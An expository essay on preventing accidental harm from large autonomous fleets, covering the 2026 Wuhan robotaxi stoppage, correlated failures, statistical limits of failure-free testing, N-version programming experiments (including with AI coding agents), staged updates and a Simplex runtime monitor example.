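# Predictability and testing as safeguards against accidental harm from large autonomous fleets

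## What a fleet is, and why its accidents differ from those of a single machine

An autonomous fleet is a group of machines, such as robotaxis, delivery robots, drones or solar inverters, that share one design and act without a person commanding each move. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless cars from Apollo Go, the Chinese company Baidu's robotaxi service, stalled in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Reuters reported that police blamed a "system failure" and said the passengers got out uninjured.

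To prevent accidents with single machines, engineers list what could go wrong, design against it and test the result. Most of that practice carries over to fleets, but a fleet's machines can also fail together. A defect in the cars' shared design, or in a network they all depend on, can strand hundreds of them in the same minute, whereas a worn brake strands only one. Two safeguards against such accidents are predictability, which is how well people can say in advance what a device or fleet will do in given conditions, and testing, which shows whether they were right. Attacks and deliberate misuse call for other defences and are a separate subject.

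### Devices, fleets and swarms

A *device* is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them without an operator's command for each action. One example is a delivery robot that brakes for a pedestrian. Another is a solar inverter (the box that converts current from solar panels for the grid) that measures the grid's voltage and adjusts its own output. A drone whose pilot steers every turn by radio is not a device in this sense. Devices do not have to be intelligent. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) treats autonomy as a matter of degree and distinguishes it from intelligence. An inverter that follows a few fixed rules has hardly any intelligence, but it is still a device because nobody approves its individual actions.

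A *fleet* consists of many devices with the same or nearly the same design, whether or not they cooperate. The Wuhan taxis would be a fleet even if the cars never exchanged messages. A *swarm* is a fleet whose members coordinate through local interaction, with no central controller. For example, fifty farm robots might each keep a distance from the neighbours they can sense until the group has spread evenly over a field. No robot's program contains an instruction to spread evenly. The pattern arises from the robots' interaction, and engineers call it emergent behaviour. Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025) write in *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* that an emergent property is a bug in ordinary engineering, whereas the designer of a swarm wants it.

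### Accidents, hazards and specifications

The textbook chapter *Safety* defines an *accident* as an undesired or unplanned event that causes harm, and a *hazard* as a condition of the system in which an accident can happen. Its example of a hazard is a delivery robot going too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians. If the pavement is empty, this hazard doesn't lead to an accident.

The definition of harm is less settled. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares the industry's standards. ISO 26262, the general standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, defines harm as physical injury or damage to persons. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, includes any substantive adverse outcome, such as damage to property or the environment. On the police account, the Wuhan stoppage caused no harm in the first sense, though it plainly disrupted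 the city. The wider definition suits fleets better because much of the effect of a stalled fleet is obstruction. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. None definitively injured anyone, but delaying a fire engine puts the people waiting for it at risk.

*Operating conditions* are the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances for which a device is approved. A car might be approved only for dry weather, on certain streets, below 60 km/h. With older machines, a person was responsible for staying within the limits, as when a pilot declines to take off in a storm, but a driverless car has to do this itself. Koopman and Widen point out that refusing to start a trip is the easier part, since the car also needs to respond acceptably when an unforeseen event takes it outside its operating conditions mid-trip. Such an event may affect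 a whole fleet at once, as when a cloudburst pushes every robotaxi in a city outside its limits within a few minutes.

*Verification* is checking that a system meets its specification, and *validation* is checking that the specification, or a model, is right for the real world. Suppose a specification requires a car to stop within ten seconds of losing its data link. If engineers cut the link a thousand times on a test track and the car stops in time every time, verification has succeeded. No number of these tests would show whether a car should stop in the fast lane of an elevated ring road, which is a question for validation.

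### Reliable, predictable, understood

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study of military AI for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) argues that an intelligent system should do what people expect, and for reasons they can understand. A system can be predictable without being understandable. For example, a self-driving car's neural network may identify pedestrians in nearly every test image, so users rightly expect the car to brake, even though nobody can say which features of the image the network relies on. Users can predict what the car will do as long as the streets resemble the test images. When the streets change, they have little basis for prediction, which is the practical reason for wanting to understand a system as well as predict it.

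Doing what people expect can mean being reliable on average or being predictable in each case. A delivery robot that crosses 999 junctions in 1,000 correctly is reliable on average. If conditions stay the same, its operator can forecast about ten failures in the next 10,000 crossings, but cannot tell which crossings they will be. Components trained on data are prone to this unpredictability. *Safety* explains that a model that recognises a stop sign may miss it when the sign is slightly rotated or the light is poor, and that every model of any complexity has some inputs close to such a tipping point.

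A predictable device is not necessarily safe. Koopman and Widen cite a driving automation system that was programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, against traffic law, until a safety recall. Anyone who knew the program could have predicted this. Making a device more reliable does not necessarily make it safer either. *Safety* borrows an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in which thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve on a thinner tank may protect people better.

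Statisticians also call uncertainty aleatory when it comes from chance, like a gust of wind that catches a drone, and epistemic when it comes from ignorance, as when nobody has tried the drone's camera in low winter sun. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) applies this distinction to how users perceive automated systems, though users can be mistaken, and adds an "effective" predictability that takes in information beyond the other two. The original distinction is more useful here because testing can reduce ignorance, while designers have to leave a margin for chance. In a fleet, separate gusts catch separate drones, but if nobody has tried the camera in low winter sun, the same gap in knowledge applies to every drone.

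Spazian and colleagues, summarising UNIDIR's research, add that neither predictability nor understandability is static or universally measurable. Both depend on the surroundings and on how well the people involved can understand the system, so a claim that a device is predictable is incomplete without the conditions and the person making the prediction. Holland Michel, when UNIDIR later released his report on data problems in autonomous weapons, called their failure modes "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" is too strong for robotaxis, which have already failed in a way that was foreseeable, though the date was not. In 2024 Koopman and Widen described a mass stranding that followed an overload of the mobile phone network during a concert, and asked what a power cut to traffic signals would do. At the end of 2025 a power cut in San Francisco stalled the robotaxis of Waymo,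 the American operator.

### Three environment models and one closed lane

An environment model is a description used in place of the real surroundings. Engineers use the phrase for a designer's assumptions, a simulator's world and a device's own map, which go wrong in different ways.

The designer of a robotaxi has to write down what streets contain before anyone can build the car. Suppose the designer assumes that crews close lanes with orange cones, but one crew uses yellow tape and a parked truck. The car finds no cones and drives into the closed lane, as its specification allows. A mathematical proof would not prevent this error, because it takes the designer's assumptions as given. Real robotaxis have made similar errors, though not necessarily for the same reason. Koopman and Widen list one that drove through a construction zone and ended up in wet concrete, and others that dragged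 downed power lines and barrier tape along the street.

Now suppose the designer did think of tape. A simulator, the program that generates virtual streets and sensor readings for a virtual car, can still misrepresent the closure. It might show taut tape that reflects laser pulses cleanly when the real tape is wet and flapping, and drivers who leave a gap for a merging car when real drivers close up. The car could then pass ten thousand virtual closures and fail at the first real one. The defect in the car may be small, but the test has given everyone a false idea of it, which is the larger problem.

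The third model is inside the car. Koopman and Widen note that any machine with sensors has to build a picture of its surroundings from incomplete and noisy information, because some radar pulses never come back and some objects block others from view. A bus ahead may hide the tape, or the stored map may date from yesterday, when the lane was open. The car's model is then wrong for two seconds, even though the designer foresaw the closure and the simulator rendered it accurately. In one real crash, a robotaxi tracked the front half of an articulated bus, ignored the back half and ran into the bus.

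How many cars an error affects depends on its source. The bus hides the tape from only one car, but the wrong assumption about cones is built into every car at the factory, and an outdated map that the operator sends out overnight can mislead the whole fleet by morning.

### What changes with a thousand devices

The most obvious difference is exposure, because a fleet encounters rare situations more often than a single machine does. Suppose an awkward situation occurs once in 10 million kilometres. A car that covers 50,000 kilometres a year will encounter it about once in 200 years, and its designer might reasonably spend the money elsewhere. A fleet of 1,000 such cars will encounter it five times a year. The danger per kilometre is the same, but the designer can no longer ignore the situation. Exposure is also uneven. Of the 74 incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11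 took place around the Tenderloin, a small district with many emergency calls, so a citywide average would understate how often a car there encounters a fire crew.

A *shared fault*, meaning one defect or outside dependency that can make many devices fail together, is harder to deal with than separate faults. Suppose each of 1,000 cars gets stuck once a year. If the causes are separate, the operator sends out a recovery crew about three times a day. If the cars share one cause, all 1,000 may get stuck on the same evening. The yearly average per car is the same, so it can't be used to tell the two cases apart. For the same reason, a failure-free record from 1,000 cars that may share a fault is weaker evidence of reliability than the same record from 1,000 unrelated machines. Adding a spare part, the usual remedy, also helps less, because a spare of the same design has the same flaw.

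Devices in a fleet can share even a protective feature. Designers give a robotaxi a *safe stop*, a state it enters when it cannot continue, which is sensible for one car in trouble. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, attributes the Wuhan stoppage to a lost connection with the company's cloud computers, which triggered the safe stop in some 80 to 100 cars. If this press account is right, each car may have done what its designers intended, though Baidu had not published a detailed cause by September.

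Winfield and colleagues argue that swarms avoid this problem because their control is fully decentralised, which leaves no common-mode failure point. This is true of controller failure, since a swarm has no central controller to lose, but its robots can still share a software fault. The same article describes the robots of a swarm as typically homogeneous, and a bug in a program that every robot runs can affect them all, just as a server failure can.

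The members of a fleet also affect one another, even when they exchange no messages, because each is part of the others' surroundings. If a robotaxi stops in a narrow street and the one behind it finds no permitted way round, that one stops too, and a queue forms that no single car's program describes. Solar inverters can interact through the grid, because thousands of them switching off at the same frequency reading will change the frequency. Spazian and colleagues warn that hidden interactions of this kind can set up feedback loops, and think they are more likely in systems that rely on machine learning. For swarms, Winfield and colleagues adopt a set of safety questions that separately cover whether an individual robot can cause physical harm and whether the group's emergent behaviour can. The answers may differ. A warehouse robot may be light enough to bump into a person harmlessly, but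 fifty of them could block a fire exit, and testing one robot would not reveal that danger.

### How large fleets are now

Apollo Go had more than 1,000 fully driverless cars in Wuhan in April 2026, its largest deployment in China, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. On those rounded figures, the stoppage caught roughly one car in ten. The whole service covers 28 cities and has driven more than 350 million kilometres autonomously, over 240 million of them with no safety driver in the car, according to Baidu's second-quarter results as cited in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). In April the company's figures were 300 million and 190 million. Over 350 million kilometres, a situation that arises once in 10 million kilometres would already have occurred about 35 times. The Wuhan service is smaller for now, because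 the cars that returned in August operate only in outlying districts.

When Winfield and colleagues wrote, they knew of no commercial deployment of robot swarms, only demonstrations, mostly in research projects. They expected real-world use within a decade, with swarms ranging from tens of robots to millions in the case of medical nanorobots. Evidence about swarm accidents therefore comes mostly from laboratories and simulations, whereas robotaxis have a record on public streets.

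Several kinds of evidence bear on whether a fleet is safe enough. Theory, mainly statistics, helps people calculate how much a failure-free driving record proves. A mathematical proof can rule out a stated hazard if the designer's assumptions hold. Developers can use simulation to test a situation such as a closed lane a million times, but only on a simulated street. Physical trials test real devices on tracks and in laboratories, but they are expensive, so few are run. Service records show what happened on real roads, but only after the public has borne the risk. Case reports explain single failures in depth without showing how common they are. Expert judgement has to fill the remaining gaps. Developers usually assemble all this evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, which someone must then evaluate.

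## How much failure-free operation proves: the statistics of testing

An operator whose cars have driven millions of miles without killing anyone can offer that record as evidence of safety. Statisticians can calculate how strong the evidence is, provided that the car, the streets and the way people use the car stay the same. The calculation takes only a few lines for a single machine. For a fleet, it must also include how much the machines tend to fail together, which can make the same record thousands of times weaker as evidence.

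### The 3/n bound

Suppose a car has an unknown but constant chance λ of a fatal accident in each mile, regardless of what happened in earlier miles. The chance that it drives n miles without a fatal accident is (1 − λ)^n, which is very close to e^(−λn) when λ is small. Statisticians conventionally calculate a 95% upper limit on the failure rate, which is the λ at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λn = ln 20, or about 3, so the limit is about 3/n. The same formula works for hours or road crossings, so a delivery robot that has crossed 3,000 junctions without a mistake has an upper limit of about one mistake per 1,000 crossings.

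In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, of the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. They used the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as the standard to match. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a car would have to drive without a single death before its developer could claim, with 95% confidence, that it matches human drivers. Zhao, Salako and colleagues later used this figure as a benchmark for their own method in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

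The 95% means that a car with a true failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through the test. It is not the probability that the true rate is below the limit. Zhao and colleagues point out that calculating a probability for the rate itself requires starting with a belief about it.

A good design can also fail the test. A design as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. One that is twice as safe has a 22% chance, and even one that is ten times as safe has about a one in four chance of at least one death over that distance. After one death, the upper limit becomes 4.74/n, so the developer would need 435 million miles in total to make the same claim.

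A record with no failures gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. Measuring the rate requires failures, because the margin of error on a count of k events is about 1.96/√k of the count. A margin of 20% requires about 96 events. At the death rate for human drivers, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, according to RAND. Minor crashes are far more common than deaths, so a fleet can measure its minor-crash rate much sooner.

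### From 100 test cars to a working fleet

Kalra and Paddock imagined a test fleet of 100 cars driving 24 hours a day, all year, at an average of 25 miles per hour. Such a fleet would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need twelve and a half years to drive the 275 million miles and 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion. The RAND researchers concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety", as quoted in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020).

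Real fleets have since grown beyond the assumed 100 cars. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Chambers, 2025), a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, quotes the software researcher Derek Jones, who called the 400 years "just silly" and proposed 100,000 cars driving one hour a day, 250 days a year. At 25 miles per hour, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years and the 275 million in less than six months.

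Between April 2026 and Baidu's second-quarter results, the published total distance that its Apollo Go fleet had driven without a safety driver rose from 190 million to 240 million kilometres. If the additional 50 million took three to five months, the fleet was driving 1.4 to 2.4 million miles a week, although its Wuhan cars were off the road for most of that time. At this pace, driving 275 million miles would take roughly 115 to 190 weeks. The full 240 million kilometres is about 149 million miles. Even if nobody had died over that distance, the upper limit on the death rate would be 2 per 100 million miles, nearly twice the rate for human drivers in the United States.

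Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, replied to Jones that Kalra and Paddock had asked a different question, which was whether anyone could show that a car is safe enough before it goes into mass operation. It is easier to establish whether a car already in mass operation has been safe. Strigini compared the problem with certifying airliners. Regulators can see from the statistics that most large airliner types have had few accidents, but they have to judge whether a new type is one of the rare ones that will kill many passengers before engineers fix the design.

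This seems right, and it limits what a large fleet contributes. The fleet collects miles quickly because thousands of its cars are already on public streets. If their design is only as safe as human drivers, about three people will have died by the end of the 275 million miles.

### Requirements beyond the reach of testing

Aviation engineers ran into this difficulty earlier, with much lower failure rates. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a computer system whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. Such a system needs a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours, so testers would have to run a single copy for 1.14 million years to see even one failure, and one failure is too few for a sound estimate. With 10,000 copies running at once they would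 still wait 114 years, and the two NASA engineers thought such systems were usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

Developers who fix each bug as it appears can try to shorten testing by fitting a curve to the falling failure rate and extrapolating it, a technique known as reliability growth modelling. Butler and Finelli did this with published data on six experimental programs. For the first program, the curve reached the required rate after the removal of 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would have taken 340,000 years at the speed of real operation.

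Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found diminishing returns of the same kind in the test data of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, while the total time on test grew almost twelvefold. Their explanation is that testers tend to find and fix the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later fix removes a rarer fault and improves reliability less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution. In a fleet of 5,000 devices that never switch off, each of these faults would cause about one error a year.

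Fleet size is also why aviation requires such low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini note that a critical system that fails on average once in a billion hours still has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. A modern airliner has many such systems, so they did not think the requirement unreasonable.

The death rate on the roads is a much easier target. At 25 miles per hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death in 3.7 million hours, whereas the system that Butler and Finelli considered may fail only once in 10 billion hours, a requirement some 2,700 times stricter. The impossibility argument therefore rules out proving flight-control software safe by testing alone, but not comparing a robotaxi with human drivers. It would start to apply if a regulator required a robotaxi to be a thousand times safer than human drivers.

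Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, objected that some readers had wrongly credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. How much can be shown depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. Faster computers had also made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt shifted from whether tests were long enough to whether the test equipment could be trusted.

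### Counting what engineers already know

The 3/n bound leaves out everything that engineers knew about the car before its first mile. Bayesian statisticians include this knowledge as a *prior*, a probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, which they revise after the test. But nobody has grounds for a complete distribution. An assessor who picks a convenient one adds assumptions without meaning to, and when a test produces no failures, those assumptions can determine the result.

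Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires the assessor to state only a belief that the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The method then uses the probability distribution that fits this belief and leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. For a test without deaths, that distribution puts the remaining 10% of the probability just above the human death rate, where a car is too dangerous to accept but as hard as possible to tell from an acceptable one.

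The odds that the car is good start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so the test must multiply them by 19/9, or 2.11. After n miles without a death, the odds have grown by a factor of e^((p − ε)n), where p is human drivers' death rate per mile and ε is the good car's rate, a hundredth of p. The factor reaches 2.11 after 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure.

The saving depends entirely on the starting confidence. If that is 10%, the odds must rise from 1:9 to 19:1, which takes 476 million miles. At 50%, the formula gives 273 million miles, almost the same as the classical bound. At 95%, it gives zero, because the assessor already has the confidence the test was meant to provide.

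The argument then depends on what justifies the 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar systems with similar verification turned out to be free of dangerous faults. They put particular weight on simple safety subsystems that stop the car and do not use machine learning, because engineers can verify these by conventional means. Such evidence can reasonably support a modest goal, but 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers is a lot to ask of it. Zhao and colleagues concede that a developer might not be able to argue for that level. In the 2025 exchange, Strigini recalled that he and Littlewood had found the comparable claims in aviation implausible given the evidence offered.

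Once people have died, the conservative method requires far more driving than the classical one. Suppose a developer wants to claim a death rate 20% below that of human drivers after 43 deaths. By the classical calculation, the developer needs about 5 billion miles. With the same 90% starting confidence, the conservative one requires 79 billion.

### When the software or the street changes

All these calculations assume that the car and its surroundings will be the same in future miles as in past ones. Koopman (2025) objects in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, part of the same mailing-list discussion, that every software update, perhaps one a week, could invalidate the earlier experience. Chambers goes further, arguing that changing one line of code or one parameter of a neural network invalidates any claim based on safe operating hours. His example is the outage at the internet company Cloudflare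 on 2 July 2019, when one bad firewall rule took down a large part of the web.

That is too strong as a general rule, because engineers usually know something about what they have changed. Zhao and colleagues calculate how this knowledge affects the number of test miles required. Suppose version A has driven its 69 million miles without a death, and the developer releases version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no more dangerous than A, B needs no test miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, B needs 19 million miles without a death. At 80% confidence, it needs 170 million, more than A needed.

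The surprising last figure follows from the pessimism of the method. In the worst case that fits the 80% belief, A was almost perfect and B is not, so A's clean record does not reduce the doubt about B. At Apollo Go's estimated pace, even the 19 million miles would take 8 to 13 weeks, so an operator that updates its cars weekly would replace each version long before it had driven that far.

Bug fixes are changes too, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that the harm from a bad one has no upper limit. They also warn that most reliability growth models assume that fixes work. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure, so each fix restarts the count of failure-free operation.

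Changes in the surroundings have the same effect. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a car tested in summer whose developer wants to predict its failures in winter. They also apply the formula for software versions to a move from one city to another. An assessor who is 99% sure that the new city's streets are no more dangerous would again ask for 19 million miles there.

Koopman notes that the rate for human drivers also varies with many factors, and that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering comparison, such as comparing their own low-risk driving with a human average that includes high-risk driving. Jones put the share of accidents related to alcohol at 30%. If the same share holds for deaths, the rate for sober drivers is about 0.76 per 100 million miles, and the required test distance grows from 275 million miles to 393 million.

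A clean record is weak evidence about any one kind of rare situation. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of dangerous situation, from a loose horse on a ring road to a flooded underpass, and each arises once in a billion miles. Over 275 million miles, a fleet will encounter about 240 of them. The 3/n bound still holds for the total failure rate if the mix of situations stays the same, but it stops holding if one of the kinds the fleet missed becomes common, as might happen when the operator expands to a city that floods every spring. This is one reason developers deliberately look for rare situations in simulators.

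### Devices that fail together

The 3/n bound is the same whether the 275 million miles come from one car or a thousand, as long as each mile is an independent trial. The miles are not independent if the cars share a fault.

Take N devices, each of which fails on a given day with probability p. The average number of failures a day is Np, whether or not the devices fail together. The variance, which measures how widely the daily number scatters around this average, does depend on it. Each device contributes p(1 − p) to the variance. Each pair of devices contributes a further 2rp(1 − p), where r is the correlation between them: 0 if they fail independently, and 1 if they always fail on the same days. With N(N − 1)/2 pairs, the variance of the number failing comes to

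Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

A fleet of 4,000 robotaxis, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day, averages 0.4 failures a day. If the cars fail independently, two or more will fail on about 6% of days, and ten will almost never fail on the same day. If their failures are perfectly correlated (r = 1), no cars will fail on 9,999 days out of 10,000, but about once in 27 years all 4,000 will fail together, too many for a city to tow in an evening.

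A correlation far below 1 is enough to matter, because the formula multiplies it by the size of the fleet. The last column of the table gives the number of independent cars that would provide an equally precise estimate of the failure rate, which is N divided by the bracket in the formula.

| Correlation r | Average failures a day | Standard deviation | Equivalent independent cars |
|---|---|---|---|
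| 0 | 0.4 | 0.63 | 4,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 800 |
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 98 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 40 | 1 |

Suppose the 4,000 cars complete a year without any failure. If they fail independently, the operator has 1.46 million car-days of evidence, and the upper limit is about 2 failures per million car-days. If r is 1, the cars all fail together, so the same record provides only 365 independent days of evidence. The upper limit is then 3/365, or about 0.8% a day, which is 4,000 times higher.

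The same value of r can describe different kinds of accident. In this fleet, a correlation of 0.01 could mean that all 4,000 cars stop together about once in a million days, or that a tenth of them stop together about once in 10,000 days. The second is closer to what happened in Wuhan. An emergency planner would want to know which to expect, but can't tell from the variance alone.

The fleet's operator also can't learn r in time from an ordinary service record, because with r equal to 1 the fleet has a 96% chance of getting through its first year without a failure. The operator has to look for shared faults in the design itself, by listing what all the cars depend on, such as a single program, map or data link.

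### Different programs, similar mistakes

One way to guard against a shared fault is *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write their own versions of a program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. If each version fails once in 1,000 runs and the failures are independent, two given versions will fail together once in a million runs.

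*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program reads simulated radar echoes and uses 15 conditions, mostly geometrical, to determine whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million more random cases and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

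Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two cases. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on only about 126 cases, a figure calculated from the paper's test statistic. The excess is 100 standard deviations. Versions written at different universities also failed together. One Virginia version failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine version failed on all 323 of the same cases.

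A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which earlier use had already cleared of ambiguities.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) restates Eckhardt and Lee's mathematical explanation of why independently written programs fail together. The chance that two programs both fail is the product of their separate failure rates plus a covariance, which is positive if the inputs that are hard for one program are also hard for the other. Suppose 99% of inputs never cause a failure, while on the other 1% each program fails one time in ten. Each program's overall failure rate is then 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one joint failure in a million inputs, but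 the true figure is one in 10,000 because the same inputs are hard for both programs.

Knight and Leveson concluded only that the reliability of N-version programming may be lower than predicted by assuming that versions fail independently, not that the method fails. Their experiment covered one problem, most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience, and no program was longer than about 1,000 lines. A later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, *Modelling software design diversity*, finds clear evidence that diverse versions bring some gain over a single one.

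In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems that write software. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, drawn from five agent systems, 23 models and three languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and were then run on a million random cases, and 27 of those never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, while 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Joint failures were therefore 3.7 times as frequent as independence would imply, compared with about 10 times in 1986.

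Changing the programming language helped less than one might hope. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same cases. The most common error was again geometrical. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle will contain them, so these programs sometimes gave the wrong answer.

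Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. If the programs had failed independently, with the same failure counts, the groups would have averaged less than one. Voting greatly limited the effect of unusually bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. But voting could not correct a mistake that two members of a group shared. Since the experiment used one specification and one program from each combination, the exact counts would probably change in a rerun.

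Campos (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found similar results in a broader study, which tested programs written by twelve AI models on 224 problems. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the reliability gain they would have had if their failures were independent, and groups of five achieved 44%. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the share fell below 30%. An engineer who adds a second program to a robotaxi can therefore expect some benefit, but the safety case can't assume that the combined failure rate is the product of the two programs' rates.

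### A risk that does not shrink as the fleet grows

Insurers can cover separate accidents because the average over many customers is steady, but correlated failures don't fully average out. Dividing the variance formula by N² gives the variance of the fraction of the fleet that fails. As N grows, the part due to separate failures shrinks towards zero, but the part due to correlation approaches rp(1 − p). By the same reasoning, the equivalent number of independent cars can never exceed 1/r. If r is 0.01, a fleet of a million cars provides no more evidence about its failure rate than 100 independent ones would.

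Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a related theorem about expected shortfall, a measure banks use for the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. When many software agents run on one underlying AI model, expected shortfall has a floor that adding agents cannot lower. The two Federal Reserve economists derived this for software agents in finance. They describe the paper as preliminary, and its numerical parameters are illustrative. The paper gives no figure for robotaxis or drones, though the simpler variance argument applies to any devices with a positive correlation.

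Their remedy is to limit dependence on a single model before anything goes wrong, because monitoring does not lower the floor. For a robotaxi operator, this might mean running two different programs, each in half of the fleet. If the programs shared no faults, a single fault could strand at most 2,000 of the 4,000 cars. But each program would drive only half the miles, so the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be twice that of a single program driving all of them.

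## Designing for predictable behaviour, and proving it mathematically

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, engineers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, assume that the public will accept driverless cars only if they kill people a thousand times less often than human drivers do. They estimate that a developer would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that its cars meet this standard. Apollo Go's fleet would take 240 to 410 years to drive that far at its estimated pace. The engineers propose instead to prove mathematically that part of the car's behaviour is safe.

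Nobody can prove much about how a machine will behave if it may do anything anywhere, so designers start by restricting what it does and giving it simple fallbacks for when something goes wrong.

### Restrictions, diversity, local fallback and staged release

Restricting a device's operating conditions keeps it out of situations that nobody has analysed. In the 2020 conference talk *Verifying Autonomous Robots*, Dixon points out that many industrial and household robots are safe partly because of such limits. A welding robot works in a fixed area and has little contact with people, and a robot lawnmower can do only one job. A robotaxi company can choose which streets its cars use but can't keep people off those streets.

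A spare copy of a component shares its design flaws, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends combining different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. Different sensors are probably the better choice, because separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, while low sun that blinds a camera doesn't affect radar.

Local fallback prevents a network failure from making every device on the network fail. Each device carries a rule it can follow with its own sensors when the link drops. A robotaxi might store enough of the map to reach the next parking bay, and a drone might fly back to its launch site at a height reserved for it.

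Releasing updates in stages limits the damage from a bad one. Suppose an operator with 4,000 cars installs a new version on 40 of them for a week, for a total of 280 car-days. A fault that stops a car once in 100 days has a 94% chance of appearing in that week, and it can affect only those 40 cars. A fault that stops a car once in 10,000 days has less than a 3% chance of appearing. The operator will probably then install the new version on all 4,000 cars, and the fault will stop a car every two or three days.

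Some faults cannot appear in a small group. For example, a test with 40 cars will not reveal that a server overloads when 4,000 cars reconnect after an outage. An operator can reduce this risk by enlarging the group in several steps and keeping the old version ready to reinstall.

### A runtime monitor, step by step

Engineers originally used the Simplex architecture to try out new software on a running machine without endangering the machine, according to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. They now use the architecture to contain neural networks, an approach known as *runtime assurance*.

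Simplex has three parts. A complex controller, often a neural network, performs well but has no safety guarantee. A safe controller does little more than halt or steady the machine. A monitor switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the safe controller doesn't have to do everything the complex one does. It only has to keep the machine safe or return it to safety, so it can be simple enough to verify.

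A delivery robot on a pavement could use such a monitor as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

1. Several times a second, the robot reads its sensors. They show that it is moving at 2 metres per second and that a pedestrian is standing 4 metres ahead.
2. The neural network calculates a command to steer round the pedestrian. The safe controller's command is to brake.
3. The monitor checks whether the safe controller could still stop the robot in time. Braking at 2 metres per second squared takes 1 metre, and a delay of 0.2 seconds before the brakes act adds 0.4 metres. Since 4 metres is more than enough, the monitor passes the network's command to the wheels.
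4. The pedestrian steps back towards the robot. When the distance falls to 1.6 metres, which leaves a small margin, the monitor disconnects the network and the safe controller brakes. It does the same if the network's command arrives late.
5. The monitor reconnects the network once the way ahead is clear for at least 3 metres. If it reconnected at 1.6 metres, the robot might flicker between the two controllers, which can make its motion unstable.

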